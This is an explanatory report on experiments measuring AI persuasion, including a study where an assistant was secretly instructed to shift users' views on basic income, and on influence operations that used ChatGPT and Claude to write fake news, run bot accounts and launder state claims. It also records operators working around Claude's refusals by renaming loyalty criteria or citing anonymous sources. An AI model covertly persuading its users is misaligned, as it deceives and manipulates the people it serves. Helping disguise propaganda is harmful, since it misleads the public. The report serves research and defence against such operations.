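The fourth experiment in the contest with expert humans measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

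The money was real, but participants had received it only for taking part, and a pound is easy to give up. The result is good evidence that the AI's advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers, but weak evidence about regular donations or votes.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect on opinion fades, but some can last for months. In the Science experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the change remained several weeks after conversations about presidential candidates.

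The longest follow-up was in the contest with expert humans, where 2,782 participants answered the policy questions again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

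An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants being polite to the researchers. But the effect fades, so the timing of a conversation matters almost as much as how persuasive it is. A campaign would gain far more from a conversation in the last week before a vote than from the same conversation months earlier. Nobody has yet established whether repeated open conversations would maintain the effect.

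### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to talk about the chosen subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it secretly tries to change their political views.

Researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had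 a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot measure. Hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

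Part of the gap arose because many people never received the message. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the subject. Among people the assistant tried to persuade, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group.

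Fading also explains some of the difference. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, but the last hidden remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had given the assistant an opportunity to make such a remark within the previous day, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14. This figure is rough, because the researchers chose the comparison afterwards and these people may differ from the rest, but it is well under half the effect of the open conversation.

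The remaining difference is probably due to how much people read about basic income and how much attention they paid to it. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in hidden conversations and 212 in open ones. Someone who has asked for help with a household budget also has little reason to think hard about a passing remark on welfare policy. However, people who received more of these remarks did not change their minds more.

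Secrecy does not seem to explain the remarks' weak effect. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant secretly instructed to present it favourably. These conversations moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of remarks on basic income. The instructions were just as secret, but participants in the earlier test were paying attention to the subject.

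Participants' opinions moved even though they could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A reputation for taking sides may reduce a chatbot's influence more than obvious persuasive intent does. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it has a political bias.

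An open persuader's main difficulty is getting people to talk at all. Researchers pay their participants, but a campaign has to approach strangers who can ignore it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the United States and Britain who were asked to imagine such an approach judged it more harshly when it was meant to persuade and when it came from an AI. A hidden persuader doesn't have to ask for consent, but it has to wait for an opening and keep its remarks short. Even then, users in Velez and colleagues' experiment rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

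Some conditions of the experiment made hidden persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, the subject comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, and participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. But the instructions allowed only one brief mention per conversation, and the researchers had not trained the models to persuade. A less discreet company might have more effect, but at a greater risk of discovery.

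### From a conversation to an election

A chatbot could shift an election result by the full 21 percentage points only if every voter took part in the conversation immediately before voting. A hypothetical referendum with ten million voters shows how the effect shrinks at each stage.

| Stage | Assumption | Voters remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to an open conversation | 2 percent | 200,000 |
| Change their answer straight away | 21 percent | 42,000 |
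| Keep the new opinion for a month | 40 percent | 16,800 |
| Vote according to it | half | 8,400 |

The first assumption matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Voters seldom start such conversations themselves. Only about 0.7 percent of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though voting was less than three months away. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September. A campaign could contact voters itself, but no experiment described here shows how many would keep talking for ten minutes.

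The second stage uses a result for a little-discussed policy, but voters hold firmer views on many issues and on well-known candidates. Some evidence suggests that AI can change those views too. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations shifted people's views of the candidates, and Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment around elections in Canada and Poland. But these experiments measured attitudes and intentions, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so the last row of the table remains a guess.

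The table also doesn't account for the opposing campaign's chatbots. If both campaigns have equally good chatbots and reach the same number of voters, most of their effects should cancel out. The danger is greater when only one side has the technology, or when a company lets its model argue for only one side.

On these assumptions, the open campaign changes 8,400 votes, or less than a tenth of a percent. That would decide only a very close referendum, but some are that close. The petition experiments suggest that the campaign might do better by mobilising people who already agree with it, although voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

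Unlike the open campaign, a company that secretly instructs its own chatbot already has an audience. If three million of the ten million voters use the chatbot, a change of 1 percentage point is 30,000 votes, more than three times as many as the open campaign wins. The weaker method could do more harm because it reaches more people. But the estimate of 1 point is very uncertain. The margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, and Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a polarising issue or in a prominent election.

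Such a company would also risk exposure. Its instructions can work only by changing what the chatbot tells people, so an outside auditor could ask the chatbot the same everyday questions every month and notice when basic income began to appear in the answers.

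## How influence operations use generative models

Most people who run influence operations start without an audience, so they have to write their material, find readers for it, and invent citizens, reporters or institutions to spread it. Generative models can help with each of these tasks, though few operators leave all the work to them.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company can see what operators typed into its own chatbot, ChatGPT or Claude, but not what they did with a rival's model or one running on their own computers. The published cases also aren't a representative sample, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it found.

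### The tasks in an operation

An influence operation starts with deciding what the public should believe and which part of the public to target, and operators usually do this themselves. One person in Kenya gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and got back batches of 50 tweets written to look like spontaneous comment. Other operators ask a model for a strategy. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

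Influence operations also use models for audience research. The network linked to the People's Mojahedin, which had an AI agent pose as a real activist, also collected posts from more than 500 social media channels. According to Anthropic, the network sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Models suit this work because it involves reading many short texts and recording the same details about each.

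Operators then need personas. A language model can supply a name, a biography and a consistent writing style, and an image generator can supply the face. The same network animated AI-generated faces, gave them Persian voices and presented them as ordinary Iranians. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was criticising the United States. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. The operator does not have to build an audience, because the influencer already has one.

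The most familiar use is writing articles and making images. A lone operator in Bangladesh ran a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic thinks the descriptions went to another company's image generator. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The operator turned this output into videos for rural viewers with limited literacy.

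Influence operations also use models for posting and replying. KPBS (2025) describes "Sneer Review", an operation that often used ChatGPT to write a post and the comments beneath it. The operators generated critical comments about a game, then a long article claiming that the game had received widespread backlash. Other operators, described in OpenAI's June report, asked ChatGPT for code to automate account logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

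Finally, operators have to report their work to a client or superior, and investigators have learned a great deal from these reports. Sneer Review's operators had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation, and OpenAI found that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the review.

### A French advertising firm and its news sites

Anthropic traced about 70 false news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and posed as independent local newsrooms. They focused most on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake X accounts promoted the articles.

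Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists. The operators had it slant one story in opposite directions, add politics to stories that had none, and move stories to unrelated countries without their original context. They always asked for the same format, an exact length, and three or four links to other articles on the site. Software could then publish the results automatically, and the links were meant to raise the site's search ranking.

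The rewritten articles were based on real reporters' work but carried the names of journalists who did not exist. Many of the commenting accounts used AI-generated profile photos, which Claude did not make because it cannot produce such images.

The network's political positions varied from site to site, which fits a firm working for several clients. Anthropic suspects that at least one client had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. The sites published 318 articles about Congo, mostly favourable to its government, and most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks had ties to Congo. But these articles made up less than 4 percent of the sites' output. Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

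On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. That proves little, since honest newspapers often print the same agency report at about the same time. The technical evidence was stronger. Someone had registered the domains from France within a ten-week period in mid-2025, and the sites shared a single hosting set-up that led back to one operator's account.

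### A platform aimed at Malaysian voters

The second case involves a platform that clients could operate themselves. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and says the company sold access to it. The platform was disguised as a tool for detecting disinformation, but its documentation described it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

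The operators used Claude to build the platform as well as to produce its content. They used it to write software that combined census data, election results and millions of voter records, then picked out disputes over race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also used Claude to build the system that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts. New accounts behaved like ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign. A dashboard let the user choose how many artificial views a target would get, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the sitting prime minister's account. The request doesn't show that the prime minister or his staff knew about it.

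The platform supplied a false news site, Malaysia Pulse, with real Malaysian reporting that Claude had rewritten several times. It also produced dossiers accusing an opposition politician and several civil society organisations. Anthropic says the operators invented the allegations, and that Claude's research found nothing to support them.

The voter data and much of the underlying news were real, so the model's contribution was sorting, rewriting and programming. Anthropic found the account through its own monitoring and used technical traces from the account to map the rest of the operation. The operators had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

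### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute presents itself as an expert community based in Israel. Its website lists eminent scholars, publishes research and ranks countries in a "sovereignty index" that favours Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) connects the institute's promotion to a group of ChatGPT users who very likely worked from Russia. They wrote their requests in Russian and told the model to remove any sign of their native language.

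Those users mainly had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some posts appeared under the institute's name and others came from accounts posing as ordinary readers. The users also had ChatGPT write replies to real Substack users, usually inviting them to follow the institute. One operator generated posts for a German Telegram channel critical of Ukraine and the European Union, and another made logos for a dozen such channels.

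OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the website. OpenAI checked 36 of those credited to experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some of which the site credited to the wrong person. It credited a paper on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. One of the real authors was Kate Hooper, so the operators may have confused the two names while assembling a list of experts. Other text seems to have been machine-translated from a Slavic language. One article refers to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light that a German or English writer would be unlikely to use.

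In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt reports that at least three current and former experts at the council appeared on the site without having heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being the institute's partner. The institute disputed press coverage of the case in an angry, unsigned statement but did not address UNICEF's denial. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites.

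According to the article's introduction, ChatGPT helped build the institute, but OpenAI's evidence suggests that the operators built it by other means and used ChatGPT mostly to advertise it. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion and can rule out only the use of its own models, although copying an old paper doesn't require AI.

The advertising exposed the institute. OpenAI had been investigating AI-generated social media posts, which linked to the institute's website. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

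### Two false fronts exposed in October 2026

A false front is an apparently independent organisation or author that an influence operation controls. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two operations built around false fronts, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study India's relations with Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) explains that they used a persona called Mia Clark to hire, pay and direct researchers in the region. The center published more than 60 articles, many with original research. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes the researchers worked in good faith, unaware that their employer was Russian. A language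 model could have filled the website much more cheaply, but real employees can interview experts and have careers that an outsider can check.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

Their most elaborate deception combined social engineering with an influence operation. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of the events took place. A Polish report on it then prompted a far-right member of the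 European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. If the operators' account is accurate, the press reported a real event without knowing who had arranged it.

The reports to superiors helped expose the operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had wanted a shortcut and that it helped get them caught. But operators tend to exaggerate in reports to their superiors. Lautman notes that these operators claimed credit for a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had previously linked that story to Politology, a network that grew out of the businesses of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI could not tell whether Politology ran the new operation or the operators were boasting about someone else's work.

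The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian. They hid their location but wrote mainly in Persian, and their accounts appeared to originate in Iran.

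Linvill thinks AI was more than a shortcut for this operation, because it produced authentic-sounding English that legitimate outlets published. Articles in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, are weak evidence for this, because anyone can post there and staff do not review posts beforehand. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, provides better evidence because its editors published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, whose author pages the site later took down. However, nobody has tested whether those editors would have rejected the same arguments in clumsier English.

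Neither operation depended on AI for its basic method. NPR points out that OpenAI compared the Russian center to an operation in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, in which people linked to Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency posed as an independent news outlet.

### Influence sold as a service

OpenAI thinks a commercial firm may have run the Iranian campaign for hire, but it could not identify the firm. The French and Malaysian cases also fit this pattern, which Anthropic calls "influence-as-a-service". A government or politician pays a company that already has the accounts, software and staff. The buyer no longer needs the skills to run an operation, and can deny involvement if someone exposes it.

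Some of these companies also sell ordinary marketing. The Kenyan operator used the same template for government energy policy and for retail brands. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain that looked like the work of a marketing company. OpenAI had first reported on it a year earlier, but the operators returned, this time also trying other companies' AI tools to make videos. A company that depends on such work for its income has a strong reason to come back after a ban.

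Hired operators make attribution harder because their content may not reveal a consistent political interest. An investigator who looks only at what LKM's sites published could conclude that its owners supported several opposing parties. Investigators can identify the seller from technical traces, but to find the buyer they usually need a contract, a payment record or an employee willing to talk.

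Influence operations may also deceive their own clients. The Malaysian platform's dashboards showed millions of views and likes, but its own fake accounts generated at least some of them. A politician could pay for a million views without reaching a single voter. AI makes it easier to inflate these figures and to produce polished reports that present them as success.

In China, commercial firms work much more closely with the state. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how for-profit companies have become part of the state's system of censorship, surveillance and propaganda. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced a campaign against American data centres to an unnamed Chinese technology company with several regional government contracts. The contracts make a link to the state more plausible, but they do not show that an official ordered the campaign.

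### AI as the office staff

Several operators had a model write job descriptions, manuals and personnel files for the propagandists they employed. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking manager using Claude to run a local media team in the Central African Republic. Claude wrote a three-strike dismissal procedure, a scoring system for the team's articles, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The manager scored the staff's work and asked Claude which employees to keep or fire. When Claude pointed out that the scores rewarded political loyalty, the manager gave the criteria neutral names and carried on.

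Anthropic attributes this operation to Politology and says it found the account through a tip from the investigative group INPACT. According to Lautman, INPACT had found invoices showing that Politology paid for both Claude and ChatGPT.

Three Iranian state propaganda institutions used Claude in a similar way for what they called a "soft war" or "cognitive warfare" programme, meaning a non-military effort to shape opinion in Iran and abroad. Some of the programme's material attacked the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority. Anthropic identifies the institutions as the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, the Bina Cultural Observatory, and a propaganda office that ran a command room in a Mashhad seminary.

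Claude wrote their operating manuals, campaign plans, persona systems and databases of people to target, including foreign officials and opposition figures. One set of documents described nine lines of international influence work, and another contained plans for the funeral of Iran's supreme leader. Claude also turned government intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, with a plan to expand to 20. Anthropic thinks this planning work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

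That may exaggerate the benefit, because a model that writes manuals on request also makes it easier for a bureaucracy to produce far more plans than it carries out. The Mashhad group did carry out some of its plans. Dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under invented identities, and the group paid to promote this material on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

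Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so the operators used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. They then told Claude where they were, which institution employed them and what their jobs were. Official footers on the documents helped confirm these details.

### Making state claims look independent

Most readers trust a claim less when it comes from a government than when it comes from a local journalist or a foreign scholar. Operators therefore launder government claims by removing the attribution and publishing them through an outlet that looks independent. Other outlets that the operators control then publish rewritten versions, which readers may take as confirmation even though they add no evidence to the original statement.

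Malaysia Pulse republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets such as Sputnik and Xinhua after removing the outlets' names. Operators at one of the Iranian institutions attributed false claims to real American research organisations, including Brookings and RAND. An official at another said the job was "not to be the narrator, but the director". In a case involving Russian state media, an operator told Claude to delete its warnings that claims were unverified, so operations can hide a claim's uncertainty as well as its source.

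The most ambitious example targeted the United Nations. Anthropic linked one operator, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator used Claude to write human rights reports under the copied identity of a Swiss organisation. The operator also had Claude write testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates. Anthropic says this material served a party to the war in Sudan, but the UN would have received it as coming from independent local witnesses. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

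Language models help influence operations most by rewriting text. A person can remove a source's name in seconds, but a copied article still matches the original word for word, and a search engine may find it. A model can write a new version for each outlet in another language or style. The method can still fail if operators are careless, as when LKM's sites published nearly the same text within three minutes.

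### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a more ambitious system. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University discovered the 399 pages of documents, and that Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, later analysed them.

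GoLaxy's main product is an "intelligent propaganda system" called GoPro. According to documents reported by Lawfare, it collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and creates personas designed to survive. Benson and Goldstein (2026) say in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that these personas adapt to the people they engage. SC Media reports in *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* that the company uses models such as DeepSeek's.

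The researchers say GoLaxy ran campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan and worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. Defense One (2025) adds that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy denied that it had built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, or that it answered to any government body. It said its business was commercial intelligence.

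The leak is good evidence of what GoLaxy planned or offered, but weaker evidence of how well the system worked. Companies can exaggerate when they describe their own products, as the Malaysian platform did when it called its technology "military-grade". The Hong Kong campaign concerned the protests of 2020, before DeepSeek existed, so it cannot have used today's language models.

### AI agent swarms

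Personas that adapt to their targets would be more powerful if they also worked together. A swarm is a group of AI agents that pursue a shared goal, each with its own persona and memory. The agents adjust to one another and to the audience with little human direction. The accounts in an ordinary bot network instead repeat or slightly vary messages from a central program, so investigators can often find them by searching for similar posts.

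Suppose a town is arguing about whether to close a hospital. A bot network might post 200 versions of the same complaint. In a swarm, one persona could complain, another could doubt the complaint, and a third could claim to work at the hospital and win the doubter over. To readers, this would look like neighbours reaching agreement, and no two posts would match. The accounts might still share other signs of common control, such as when they were active or which servers they used.

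Among the operations that Anthropic exposed, the People's Mojahedin network came closest to this. Its members shared an AI agent platform in which each workspace had long-term memory files containing approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, and members who produced content did not need to coordinate with or even know one another. But people stayed in charge and set the strategy.

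Other operations had only some of the features. The operator linked to the United Arab Emirates gave an AI persona the same mission file in hundreds of sessions and managed about 300 fake influencer accounts. The Bangladeshi program ran with little supervision but followed a fixed sequence. The Malaysian platform used one central system to control far more accounts than either. None of these cases shows a group of agents working out its own tactics and changing them as the public responds.

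This is only weak evidence that nobody is running a swarm. A group running a downloaded model on its own computers would leave no trace in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records. The Chinese law enforcement campaigns used locally installed models, and OpenAI learned about them because one participant also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. Those reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. An agency with a working swarm would presumably have needed fewer people. But OpenAI published these findings in February 2026, and AI agents have become much more capable since.

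## Whether influence operations reach people and change opinion

Many warnings about AI and influence operations are about volume. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, says operators can now develop and deliver material at a speed and scale never seen before. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, argues that political actors can shape attitudes simply by generating large amounts of plausible, authoritative-sounding information. The full argument has four premises:

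1. The work of making content was what held influence operations back.
2. AI removes that limit.
3. The additional content reaches people.
4. People who see it change their beliefs or votes.

All four have to hold, and good evidence for one does not support the others.

### Whether content was scarce

Before generative AI, a large operation needed many writers. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran online propaganda during the 2016 US election, had a team of 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Few organisations could have hired such a team, so the cost of writing probably prevented some operators from running large campaigns.

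Repetitive content was already easy to produce, however. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) describes an operation in Poland that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017. The tweets failed to catch on and the activity fell back to zero within a couple of hours, so posting more of them would hardly have helped.

AI can produce large amounts of varied, fluent text. The best evidence from a real operation concerns DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the Russian state outlet RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Daily output rose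 to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period, and the articles covered a wider range of topics.

To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after. Reading an article from either period made people more likely to agree with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but chance could explain the difference. Readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

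Something else may have changed at DC Weekly in September 2023, so AI may not explain all of the increase in output. But the survey compared the model's articles with older ones from professional partisan outlets, which is a fairly high standard. The study supports the premise that AI removes a limit on production, but it cannot show that more people visited the site, because the survey participants read the articles at the researchers' request.

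Wack and colleagues think most of the rewritten articles were there to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper, so that an invented story placed among them would seem credible. An operation of this kind can succeed with one story even if nearly everything else it publishes fails. One invented story, that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

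### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually cannot measure changes in opinion while an operation is running, but they can see where its messages go. Nimmo's Breakout Scale sorts operations into six categories by how far their messages have spread from the place where the operators planted them:

1. The messages stay in one community on one platform, as the Polish tweets did.
2. The messages either spread to other communities on one platform, or appear on several platforms without spreading on any of them. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted to its posts.
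3. The messages spread through several communities on several platforms. The QAnon conspiracy theory was at this stage before the mainstream press reported on it.
4. Mainstream media carry the messages. In January 2017, the Los Angeles Times included tweets from two of the Internet Research Agency's fake accounts in an article about Starbucks.
5. Celebrities or politicians repeat the messages. The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim that the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, were fake.
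6. The messages lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or they call for violence. When Russian military intelligence stole Democratic Party emails in 2016, their release led the party's chair to resign.

A rating applies to one moment, and an operation can later drop to a lower category. Nimmo also stresses that the scale approximates potential impact, which may differ from actual impact. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited people to bring firearms to one of them, which put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally, about 60 came to oppose it, and nobody was hurt.

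*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale can also underrate an operation that needs only a small audience. For example, the operator linked to the United Arab Emirates who had Claude write testimony for the UN Human Rights Council would have needed to convince only a few diplomats.

### Ratings of recent operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) described five operations, none above Category Two. The table lists 15 operations that OpenAI or Anthropic rated between October 2025 and September 2026. In one of them, described in OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), operators who were probably Chinese posted cartoons and comments about American trade policy.

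| Operation | Rated by | Date | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop News", Russian marketing firm | OpenAI | October 2025 | 2 |
| "Nine-emdash Line", China | OpenAI | October 2025 | 2 |
| "Trolling Stone", defence of an alleged Russian cult leader | OpenAI | February 2026 | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", pro-Russian articles in Africa | OpenAI | February 2026 | Low 4 |
| "Fish Food", Russia's Rybar network | OpenAI | February 2026 | High 3 |
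| "Tech and Tariffs", China | OpenAI | June 2026 | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | OpenAI | August 2026 | Low 3 |
| Radio in the Central African Republic, Russia | Anthropic | September 2026 | 4 |
| LKM's false news sites, France | Anthropic | September 2026 | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform, Turkey | Anthropic | September 2026 | 2 |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Anthropic | September 2026 | 3 |
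| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | September 2026 | 3 |
| People's Mojahedin network, Iranian exiles | Anthropic | September 2026 | 2 |
| Batches of tweets in Kenya | Anthropic | September 2026 | 1 |
| Operator linked to the United Arab Emirates | Anthropic | September 2026 | 3 |

These ratings are higher than those of 2024, but some look too high. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three although it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. By Nimmo's definition, an operation that appears on several platforms without spreading belongs in Category Two. OpenAI lowered its rating of Stop News from Three to Two after other researchers investigated the operation's supposed partnerships with British websites. The partnerships were probably fictional, and the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material without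 the sites' knowledge.

An operation can be rated in a high category and still have a tiny audience. Trolling Stone got its rating because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles, but its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. Stop News had 172 followers on its main X account. The Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, which OpenAI linked to law enforcement, posted YouTube videos that got at most four views each. Anthropic found that most of the content in its cases attracted little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest genuine reach came through state media.

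### A radio station in Bangui

The operation in the Central African Republic could already reach the public through Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts on 98.9 FM. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner mercenary group created and funded the station in 2017.

The Russian-speaking manager in Bangui who had Claude score the local staff's loyalty also used it to write the station's daily content. The manager supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts. Most of the material Anthropic sampled either praised Wagner and the country's government or attacked France and the opposition. The manager told Claude to drop the formatting habits that make text look AI-generated, and most of the results read like the work of a local journalist. Telegram channels amplified the material, and local news outlets carried it.

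The manager coordinated this work with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS, and with the Russian House, a cultural centre in Bangui. The operators also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a Russian training programme for foreign journalists. Listeners could then mistake official Russian material for ordinary national programming.

Beyond the radio work, the manager kept files on opposition politicians, drafted statements for Russian House spokespeople, and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. The manager also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the manager then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

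Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because local outlets carried its material, and gives no figures for how many people listened or what they believed. An operation does not break out by broadcasting on its own station. Anthropic put the People's Mojahedin network in Category Two, even though it has satellite television and shortwave radio, because its content stayed within its own media and accounts. AI probably made the Bangui staff more productive, but Wagner had set up the station five years before ChatGPT existed.

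### Claude in Russian state newsrooms

Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users prepared material for Russian state media, but it did not rate this activity on the Breakout Scale. The outlets already had professional editors, and Claude did sub-editing, which let one employee produce far more.

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition social media posts into Russian-language articles. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti published them. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories to make them look independently confirmed. A contractor used Claude to write Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American service and also supplied a Telegram channel that posed as independent local commentary.

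An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to turn Russian newswires and statements by the foreign intelligence service and the defence ministry into screen captions, short headlines and voiceover scripts for live television. Anthropic confirmed that at least one of these texts went on air. It also found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly.

The known audiences ranged from about 2,000 views for one Telegram post to the viewership of a global television channel. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output Claude had helped to write. The outlets also had their viewers before their staff used AI, and those viewers would see a caption whether a person or AI wrote it. These cases are therefore good evidence that AI-written propaganda reaches people, but not that AI increased its reach.

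### Distribution as the main obstacle

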